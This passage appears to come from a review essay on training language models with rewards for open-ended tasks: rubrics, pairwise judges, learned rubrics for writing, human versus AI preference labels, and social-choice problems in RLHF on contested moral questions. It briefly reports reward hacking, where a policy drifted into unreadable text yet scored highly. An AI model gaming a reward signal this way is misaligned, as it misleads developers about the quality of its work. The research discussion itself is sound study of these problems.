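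In a less reassuring example from the science set, the question is how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model still produced seven criteria, including one, labeled important, for explaining what immulcifiers do. It copied the mistake in the question, and most of its criteria go beyond the reference answer.

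Whoever writes a rubric also decides what counts as quality. This matters little for a question about bicarbonate dosage, but on a contested moral question the choice of criteria may determine which view scores highest.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their baseline used the same judge without a rubric, asking only for an overall rating. The best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because that test has an answer key. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but GPT-4o-mini, the same judge used in training, decided whether responses met them.

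A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out for testing, separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
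| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Rubrics therefore help on this measure, but a good part of the best result comes from having an expert's answer. The exact weights seem to matter much less. In a further test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

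Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize bad reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

### Judging writing in pairs

A judge can say with fair certainty whether a response recommends a dose. But the clarity of a story's plot is a matter of degree, and judges tend to be better at saying which of two stories has the clearer plot. Much of the work on writing therefore uses comparisons.

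Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built a judge of this kind at Alibaba, mainly for Chinese writing. Given two responses, the judge writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each response. The team trained the judge itself with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it gave the higher score to the response that annotators had preferred.

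To train the policy, they sampled a group of responses, picked one at random as a temporary reference, and had the judge compare the others with it. Responses that beat the reference received +1, and the others received −1. They discarded the group if the verdicts were too lopsided, for example when the reference was unusually weak. Because the reference always comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

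Jia and colleagues present this as a way of bringing verifiable rewards to writing. But the method is at least as close to RLHF as to RLVR, because the judge's reference answers are human preferences from about 10,000 writing comparisons, selected from a larger in-house collection.

The judge was also not very accurate, agreeing with annotators on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday copywriting pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Alibaba's conventional reward model, trained on more data, reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Yet the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 3.84 on the team's own writing test, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the conventional model. The second policy had drifted into unreadable text, a case of reward hacking, but still got the highest score on a public writing benchmark. A judge that is right only slightly more often than chance can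 still be useful if its mistakes are scattered rather than all favoring the same bad habit, because scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

Developers already use pairwise judges to train released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes training with verifiers on checkable tasks and with a pairwise judge on the rest. The judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and penalizes excessive length. It too was trained on preference data, and a second model cut the judge's reward whenever it reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning.

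Motwani and colleagues combined comparisons with a rubric. Their judge is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, so they need neither a stronger model nor human comparisons. For each criterion, a story's reward is the share of other stories in its group that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones split the other half equally.

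The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. These models kept improving on their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. With a fixed rubric, gains leveled off within a few hundred steps. When they kept adding criteria, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps.

The experiment also shows that some qualities are easier to turn into criteria than others. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the full method beat the starting model 73.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced comparisons with absolute scores, the win rate fell to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the same replacement reduced the improvement only from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria, since a judge can check whether a response lists a treatment's side effects more reliably than it can rate a plot.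 Judging health advice becomes much like a checkable task when quality is broken into parts, but judging the parts of a story still depends on taste.

### Learning the criteria from expert writing

All these methods assume that the judge can tell good writing from bad. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested that assumption in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They removed one section from each of a set of published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A second model then compared the replacement with the original, seeing the pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

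The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics from a standard prompt, the AI section scored higher every time. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results a section should convey. The models' sections covered as many of these as possible and read like miniature versions of the whole paper, while the human writers had left much out on purpose. Training against such a judge would teach a model to write more of what people call AI slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) independently reports that capable reasoning models could not reliably identify slop.

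Li and colleagues assumed that the published originals were better than the replacements and did not ask readers to compare them. The assumption is reasonable for carefully selected papers, but the percentages measure how often the judges disagreed with that assumption, not how often readers would have disagreed with the judges.

One approach is to learn rubrics from expert writing. A model follows a set of instructions to write rubrics, and a judge uses the rubrics to score a section written by a human and one written by an AI. When the AI section wins, another model revises the instructions so that the human section scores higher. The revisions are meant to find real differences in quality, not superficial signs of who wrote the text. In a trial on 13 papers, the average human score started 4.2 points below the AI score and ended 2.8 points above it on papers not used for the revisions.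 The revised rubrics gave more credit for leaving things out and for keeping to the purpose of the section.

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the learned rubrics. For paper sections, they repeated the process, learning new rubrics to catch the faults that remained after training. GPT-5.6 judged the final results, on a scale where the human original scores 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
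|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

By these scores, a fairly small model beat the strongest commercial models on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the poor Wikipedia result partly to the judge used in training, which was too weak to distinguish human articles from AI ones.

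Each model's score for paper sections is its lowest result across three sets of rubrics, two of which the Qwen model had trained on. On the third set, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.6. On one of the other sets, eight of the ten models tested scored higher than the human originals, although the rubrics were learned in order to score the humans higher. Rubrics tuned to expose one model's faults evidently do not always expose those of other models.

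There is also evidence that the rubrics measure writing quality and not just signs of human authorship. Human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers but by only 0.37 on poorly written ones. If the rubrics picked up only signs of human authorship, the two gaps should be about equal.

Even good rubrics missed some plain features of the text that an exact check could catch. On the story task, training raised the model's average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. When the researchers added a small program that compared such features with the human text, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

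Meta first published this work as a blog post in September 2026, when Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article about the post, describes the same experiments as the October report, with nearly the same figures. One of the few differences is GPT-5.6's Wikipedia score, which is 7.9 in the article and 8.9 in the report. The post and the report therefore describe the same study, so the report does not independently confirm the post.

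### Hiding an answer in the task

Another way to avoid relying on a judge's taste is to rebuild the task so that it contains an answer hidden from the model. Suppose one model describes a photograph and another has to pick it out from 20 similar ones. A program can check whether the second model picked the right photograph, so nobody has to rate the description.

Li and colleagues used a version of this idea in a separate experiment on working with people. Users often reveal what they want gradually, and it is hard to score directly how well a model handles this. The team turned programming problems that came with tests into conversations in which a simulated user supplied requirements and feedback over several turns, then ran the original tests on the model's code at the end.

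On contest problems presented as conversations, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B from 37.2% to 50.6%. Training on the same problems in their original form raised it only to 38.0%. The exact check was important. In a smaller model, training raised the average over three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0 when the team prepared the training conversations by running the code, but only to 25.0 when it used a language model's verdicts instead.

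The hidden tests, however, reward working code rather than a good user experience. On a benchmark of longer software tasks, the 27B model solved more problems after training, but the simulated user also had to correct it more often. The photograph game similarly rewards any description that identifies the picture, however clumsy, and there is no hidden answer for judging how moving a story should be.

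### Human evaluations of the trained models

Most of the gains described so far are scores given by other models. Su and colleagues had a model grade their policies' answers, and Gunjal and colleagues relied on a model for everything except the multiple-choice test. Three of the studies also asked people to compare the trained models' writing with that of other models:

| Study | The trained model's opponent | Human judges | Result for the trained model |
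|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Its own starting point, after supervised fine-tuning | Evaluators, 166 items | 47 better, 106 the same, 13 worse |
| Jia and colleagues | The same starting point, trained with a conventional reward model | Evaluators, 166 items | 28 better, 120 the same, 18 worse |
| Motwani and colleagues | Its own starting point | Three professional annotators, 500 pairs each | Preferred 70.5% of the time |
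| Li and colleagues, paper sections | Its own starting point | The researchers | Preferred 16 times to 2 |
| Li and colleagues, stories | Its own starting point | The researchers | Preferred 19 times to 1 |

Motwani and colleagues have the best evidence for this view. Their professional annotators saw the stories in random order and agreed unanimously on 71% of the comparisons. But those comparisons were only between the trained model and the model it was trained from. The finding that adding criteria gradually works better than using a fixed rubric is based on judgments by language models.

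Meta's claim to have solved AI slop has much weaker support. It rests on 38 blind human comparisons, all made by the researchers themselves, and 18 of these concerned sections of their own papers. Authors know their own papers best, but these researchers had also designed the training and knew which faults it was meant to remove. In these comparisons, they judged the trained model only against the untrained Qwen model, so the claim that it writes better than the leading commercial models depends entirely on the learned rubrics.

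Only Jia and colleagues had people compare their method with a conventional reward model, the most important comparison for choosing between criteria and learned preferences. Evaluators saw no difference in 120 of the 166 cases and split 28 to 18 in the other 46. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Both rewards came from human preferences, so even a clear win for their method would not have shown that written criteria can replace those preferences.

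## The view that open-ended quality has to be learned from human preferences

The judge in Jia and colleagues' experiment writes out principles before it scores, but it learned which principles matter from annotators' choices. Some researchers think relying on human choices is unavoidable. People can often tell which of two stories is better without being able to say why. If they cannot state their standard, nobody can write it into a rubric, and a model has to learn it from their choices.

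The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. Lambert makes a similar argument about language models. Nobody can write a formula for what people want from a response, so developers use people's comparisons of responses instead. Lambert considers these comparisons so rich in information that they are hard to replace.

### What choices reveal that criteria miss

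The author of a rubric has to name each quality, and a judge has to recognize it from the name. A reward model needs neither step, because its training strengthens whatever internal features help predict people's choices, whether or not anyone has a word for them. It can also learn trade-offs, such as how far wit makes up for a weak ending, which a rubric's author would have to guess and express as weights.

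In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much written criteria miss. They gathered 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in practice, including stories with upvotes, papers with acceptance decisions, and code changes that maintainers had accepted or rejected. For each of 42 tasks, they built three predictors of which texts had succeeded. The first used only programs, the second added written criteria judged by a language model, and the third was a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes.

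The directly trained model predicted best on nearly all tasks. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and criteria together recovered at least 85% of its advantage over guessing. In humor, creative writing and peer review, they recovered between 61% and 85%. Humor was at the top of that range, which surprised the researchers.

Given a popular and an unpopular Reddit story, a predictor with 8 criteria ranked the popular one higher 61% of the time. With 144 criteria it reached 66.5%, and the researchers estimated that searching for more criteria would add almost nothing. The directly trained model reached 79%. Some of its lead came from clues unrelated to quality, and its score fell toward 73% as the researchers removed them. Better ways of combining the criteria did not close the gap, so the trained model had apparently learned features that the criteria missed. When annotators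 examined texts that the model rated much higher than the criteria did, they often pointed to clarity, a twist or novelty. These qualities are hard to define precisely enough for a judge to apply.

Spangher and colleagues found that the gap between criteria and the trained model was largest for popular votes and smallest for expert selections. On best-of lists of stories, criteria did as well as the trained model. Part of the gap may therefore reflect popular fashion rather than fine judgment. This makes it less certain that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, which Spangher and colleagues do not claim.

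A companion study, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), tested whether words can convey a concept to a model. One model labeled texts according to a written definition, and a second model tried to reconstruct the definition from the labeled texts alone. This worked well for concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as a joke that ends with a surprise. For others, such as "comic voice", it seemed likely to keep failing even with larger models and better definitions. People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that models did poorly on, so human judgment contains a usable signal that written instructions do not convey. But putting examples in the prompt helped little, so these concepts may also be hard to learn from human choices.

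### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Many developers now use language models instead of people to make the comparisons, which costs much less. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are high in noise (random errors) and low in bias (errors that consistently lean the same way, such as favoring long answers), while AI-generated preference data are the reverse.

Suppose that human annotators pick the better of two responses 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently. An AI judge is right 90% of the time on most pairs. But it likes long answers, and in the fifth of pairs where the better response is the shorter one, it is right only 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, so a single AI label is more reliable than a single human one. The picture changes when a developer collects several labels for each pair and takes the majority:

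| Labels per pair | Human majority is right | AI majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 74% |
| 5 | 76% | 79% |
| 25 | 94% | 80% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

Errors in human labels cancel out as more labels are added. The majority vote of the AI labels is still correct on only 80% of pairs, because each additional label repeats the same mistake on the remaining fifth. A developer can get the benefit of additional human labels without collecting 25 for any one pair, since a reward model averages over many similar pairs. A reward model trained on the AI labels would learn to reward length for its own sake.

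The example assumes that one response really is better and that human errors are independent. If annotators share a bias, hiring more of them will not remove it. The rule of thumb is also a practitioner's generalization. Lambert notes that no study has focused on the best balance of human and AI labels across a wide range of tasks, although some research supports sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

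### How far human raters agree

Averaging raters' labels brings them closer to a common standard only if the raters share one. Raters agree moderately on general helpfulness. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowd workers compared short replies to everyday instructions. One worker's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when either the worker or the majority, but not both, called a tie.

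Agreement on matters of taste and tact depends heavily on who the raters are. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from graduate creative-writing programs and 516 other college-educated people compare literary excerpts by human writers with AI excerpts, all in the style of famous authors. In *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts scored texts by language models. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people and clinically trained experts rated emotional-support replies.

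The table gives agreement as kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The figures for lay raters on emotional support use a closely related measure.

| Judgment | Experts | Lay raters |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, human text against text from a prompted AI (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Writing quality, human text against text from an AI trained on the author's books (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
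| Quality of AI-written texts (*RAVEL*) | 0.71 | – |
| How well a reply soothes (*What Users Cannot See*) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| How well a reply reframes the problem (*What Users Cannot See*) | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Raters agree more easily when responses differ widely in quality, so agreement figures from different studies are not strictly comparable. But in each study that tested both groups, experts agreed far more than lay raters did.

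Lay readers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08), but averaged over thousands of judgments they had a clear preference, the opposite of the trained writers'. The study's odds ratios imply that when the AI worked from a prompt alone, trained writers preferred its excerpt on writing quality about 27% of the time and lay readers about 57%. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise found two main groups of readers. The mostly lay group gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to themes and expressive style.

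Human preference data are low in bias only relative to the taste of the people who supplied them. General readers' taste may be the right target for a mass-market product, but for literary fiction it would be a bias that more data from the same people could not correct.

### When ratings and rankings conflict

An annotator can rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 7, or can rank one response above another. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on the same 500 pairs of responses, using 13 workers for the ratings and 13 for the rankings. Rankings inferred from the ratings matched the direct rankings only 40.6% of the time. In many of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

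In one case, the workers who ranked the responses preferred a dense one to one they found dull, while the workers who rated them marked the same response down for being dense and not following the instructions. Differences between the two groups could explain some of the conflict. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's own ratings and rankings agreed only 42% of the time, so asking for a rating rather than a ranking probably matters too.

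How people judged the responses affected which training data looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's rankings and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses, the ranking-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated each response separately, the two sets of picks did about equally well.

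### Standard reward models on matters of taste

Even if human choices contain information about taste, reward models may not learn it. On common tests, the worse response often contains a factual error, includes unsafe content or ignores an instruction, so a reward model can score well by detecting such faults. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests reward models with those clues removed.

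The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 of Chinese, in eight genres that include fiction, poetry and advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. Guessing would give 50%:

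| Type of model | Number tested | Average accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General language models as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that reason before scoring | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

The 81.8% that the paper highlights for reasoning reward models is the English score of one small model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. Among the general judges, reasoning models did no better than the rest, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. Something other than reasoning may therefore explain RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's success.

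The benchmark has other weaknesses. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so length is not fully controlled. One of the four standard reward models was built for mathematics, though leaving it out raises the average score by only about a point. That model and a much larger one have almost identical English scores in every genre, which looks like a copying error. The claim that standard reward models are statistically indistinguishable from chance is also too broad. One scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, while random guessing would almost always score within three or four points of 50%.

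The annotators also worked from a written rubric after eight hours of training. A low score therefore shows that a reward model's judgments differed from this panel's standard, which may be partly because the model was trained on other people's preferences.

### Later tests and their meaning for the view

Newer judges have improved only a little. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 263 of the same pairs and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 63.9%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and GPT-5.2 52.7%. The margin of error on so few pairs is about six points, so GPT-5.2's score is consistent with guessing, but Qwen's is not. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but left the other judges' scores about the same or slightly lower.

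*C2* (2026) reports a related problem on a broader set of preference tests. A reasoning reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it had written itself, falling to 52.8% in one comparison. Rubrics from a larger model worked much better.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a reward model trained on general-purpose comparisons also learns taste. They don't favor checklists either, since adding a rubric barely helped on the same pairs. More plausibly, developers need choices about the right kind of writing from people whose taste they want to reproduce. The models that Spangher and colleagues trained on choices within a single field support this. When the trained model and the criteria picked different stories for the same prompt, the trained model's pick was the readers' favorite 1.5 times as often as the criteria's pick. For predicting which papers would be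 highly cited, the ratio was 4.4. The researchers did not train a policy with either predictor as the reward, so they have not shown that the better predictions lead to better writing.

Models can also learn what people cannot put into words by imitating their writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, without any preference labels. Trained writers had strongly preferred human excerpts to those from prompted models, but after fine-tuning they chose the AI excerpt on writing quality 58% of the time. A good book reflects thousands of its author's unstated judgments, and a model can absorb some of them. The argument from tacit judgment therefore supports learning from people, but it does not establish that models must learn from people's comparisons.

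## The view that contested moral questions should not be reduced to one score

Training a model on people's comparisons or books requires deciding which people to learn from. On a question such as whether assisted dying should be legal, that decision can determine the answer. Some researchers also object that learned preferences and correctness checks both give each response a single number. Numbers always form a ranking, so training on them assumes that there is one correct ranking of the possible responses.

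This assumption is explicit in a correctness check, because an answer key for the assisted-dying question would have to contain a yes or a no. A rubric can leave out the yes or no, but its weighted total still ranks every response. The assumption is harder to see in a reward model, where the fitting procedure turns disagreement in the raters' data into one score per response.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues treat that procedure as a voting rule that nobody chose. Scholars have studied such rules for centuries in social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision. A 2024 position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, had already urged developers to use this theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

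### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of the answers

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response X, which supports legalizing assisted dying, and 40% prefer response Y, which opposes it. The Bradley–Terry model gives X a lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

The ideal policy includes a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so with a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1, this lead multiplies the odds of X against Y by $e^{4.05}$, or $1.5^{10}$, which is about 58. A policy that started out producing X and Y equally often ends up producing X 98% of the time.

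Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule. When a share $p$ of raters prefers a response to its only rival, its probability under the ideal policy is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{1/\beta}$. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. From an even start, the ideal policy produces X this often:

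| Raters who prefer X | KL weight 1 | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Many developers also collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict, as Halpern and colleagues note. This removes the 40% who disagreed before training starts, so the data show X winning every time. An answer key that recorded the majority view would have the same effect in RLVR. X would receive a reward of 1 and Y a reward of 0, and without a KL penalty, nothing in the training objective would encourage the policy to keep producing Y.

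These figures are for the ideal policy, which real training runs do not reach. A larger KL weight weakens the amplification but preserves the starting model's leaning. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines starting models that favor one response by 99 to 1. If 60% of raters prefer the other response, its probability rises from 1% to only about 1.5%, even with a KL weight of 1. The paper calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

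Amplifying the majority view is useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagree with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues point out that much of this disagreement is probably random error.

Slocum and colleagues propose a method called Soft Preference Learning for cases where the variation is worth keeping. The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses both plausible under the starting model and varied, and their method weights these two effects separately. At one setting, if the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses and raters split 60–40 between them, the trained model's responses also split 60–40. In their experiments, quality began to fall at that level of variety, and a middle setting worked best.

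Proportional sampling is also an odd way to treat an individual, because someone who asks about assisted dying once gets only one side of the argument, chosen at random. The balance exists only across many users. A response that sets out both positions would probably serve most people better, but adding this third option creates a new problem.

### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose raters now compare three responses. One argues for legalization, one argues against it, and a balanced one gives both cases without a verdict. The raters fall into three groups:

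| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters who dislike fence-sitting | 40% | For | Against | Balanced |
| Opponents | 30% | Against | Balanced | For |
| People who want both sides | 30% | Balanced | For | Against |

Each rater's preferences are consistent, but 70% of raters prefer For to Against, 70% prefer Against to Balanced, and 60% prefer Balanced to For. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because For would have to score higher than Against, Against higher than Balanced, and Balanced higher than For.

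Training on human preferences still gives each response a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed population ranks responses by Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to another, averaged over the other responses. This is because the model fits best when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

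The table below shows the results of fitting the model to these three groups and training with a KL weight of 0.1 from an even start. The last column shows the outcome of an alternative, Nash learning.

| Response | Borda count | Share of responses after RLHF | Share after Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 55% | 75% | 40% |
| Against | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Balanced | 45% | 5% | 40% |

The RLHF policy gives the pro-legalization response about fifteen times as often as the balanced one, although 60% of raters prefer the balanced response when comparing the two.

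Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. It trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for a policy whose responses would lose to those of any other policy at most half the time. When preferences form a cycle, that policy mixes several responses. But Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that it mixes only when no single response beats all the others by majority. Nash learning therefore solves the problem of cycles but does not protect minorities in general. In the 60–40 case, X beats its only rival, so without a KL penalty Nash learning would produce X every time, which is worse for the minority than ordinary RLHF.

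Liu and colleagues show that if at least three raters rank responses according to a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Moral opinions are more orderly than this model assumes. If everyone ranked responses by how close they came to their own position on a line from "for" to "against", majority preferences could not form a cycle. The example has a cycle because the supporters put the balanced response last. How often real raters do this is an empirical question that the theorem does not answer, so cycles may or may not be common.

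### Copies of an answer can change the winner

The Borda count can also change the winner when someone adds a paraphrase of an existing answer, even without cycles. In the original case, 60% of raters prefer X to Y. Suppose we add a clumsy paraphrase of Y, the same 60% prefer X to both versions, and 90% of all raters prefer the original Y to the paraphrase. Y now has the highest average win rate at 65%, compared with 60% for X and 25% for the paraphrase. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a starting policy that gives each answer equal probability, the ideal policy goes from producing X 98% of the time to producing Y 81% of the time, though no rater's view on assisted dying has changed.

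Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, because sampled responses often include many versions of the same answer. The balance between two moral positions can then depend on how many ways the model phrased each one. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This requires a measure of similarity between answers, and on moral questions changing one word can matter more than rewriting the whole answer.

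One advantage of the rule is that it tends to favor responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. A developer whose product serves the whole public may want this, though critics complain that it rewards blandness.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, federal aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from a paragraph about the grants, and the other 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving the paragraph out, so training removes it.

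Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many it collects, because populations with very different stakes can produce the same votes. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, asking each rater for two comparisons, or for the best of three responses, provides enough information to account for how strongly people feel. But giving more weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme views outweigh everyone else. Raters who understand the system also have a reason to exaggerate or misreport.

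To test one alternative to a single score, the researchers trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training input did not record which quality each rater had judged. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so on 4%, but was useless for judging helpfulness.

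They then trained a model to output a range of possible scores for each response, which is wide where the two kinds of judgment conflict. The range alone did not help, and the model failed on 32% of jailbreaks. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut that rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but applying it to assisted dying would also be a moral choice, because it would steer the model away from whatever any large group dislikes.

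### One number and many reasons

These problems come from combining the views of many people. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a single reward is also a poor fit for one person's moral judgment. They write about reinforcement learning in general, not language models, and draw on the branch of philosophy that studies how moral and other norms are structured.

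Their example is someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still counts, which is why the rescuer owes the friend an apology. Philosophers distinguish the overall verdict from the reasons that contribute to it. A standard reward rates an action in only one respect, so it can record the verdict or one of the reasons, but not the conflict between them.

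Some researchers give an agent several reward functions, one for each value. Knoks and Slavkovik consider this an improvement, but they criticize a prominent version that ranks the values in a fixed order and satisfies the most important one first. A child's welfare outweighs a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but a serious promise may outweigh a trivial benefit to a child, so no fixed order gets both cases right.

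The objection to a single score is weaker for language models than it first appears. A reward model scores a whole response in its context, so it can weigh welfare and promises differently from case to case and give a higher score to a response that mentions an apology. The score can therefore depend on many reasons, but it does not record them, or whether two groups of raters gave similar scores for opposite reasons.

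Dargasz (2025) tries to keep that record in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In a simulation, a delivery robot learns from the corrections of a "moral judge". It learns explicit rules, such as that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and which rule takes priority when two conflict. The resulting decisions are much easier to inspect, but someone still has to act as the judge.

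### Training on written principles

A more practical way for developers to make moral choices explicit is to write them down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own responses using written principles. A model also uses the principles to compare pairs of responses, and these comparisons replace some of those made by humans. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns the text of the company's safety policies and how to reason about them before it answers. Both companies have published documents that describe how their models should behave.

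Written principles have advantages over asking raters case by case. Outsiders can read a principle and object to it, the developer can change it without recruiting a new panel, and the result depends less on who labels the data. But the people who draft the document must still combine different views about which principles to include, as Halpern and colleagues observe, and whoever applies the principles to particular cases must resolve the disagreements that remain.

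Principles can conflict even when everybody accepts them. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A model should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. Reassuring the user, listing alarming possible causes and recommending a doctor each put a different principle first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about "avoid harm" and "respect free speech", which do not specify how to weigh one against the other in a borderline case.

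Anthropic's account of the original method, which Buyl and colleagues quote, shows how a training procedure can settle such conflicts without anyone deciding them. The model made each judgment using one principle drawn from the list. If two principles favor opposite responses and are drawn equally often, the labels split evenly, as they would in a divided population, and the reward model combines them in the same way. Each entry on the list in effect counts as one vote, so a principle that appears in three different wordings counts three times.

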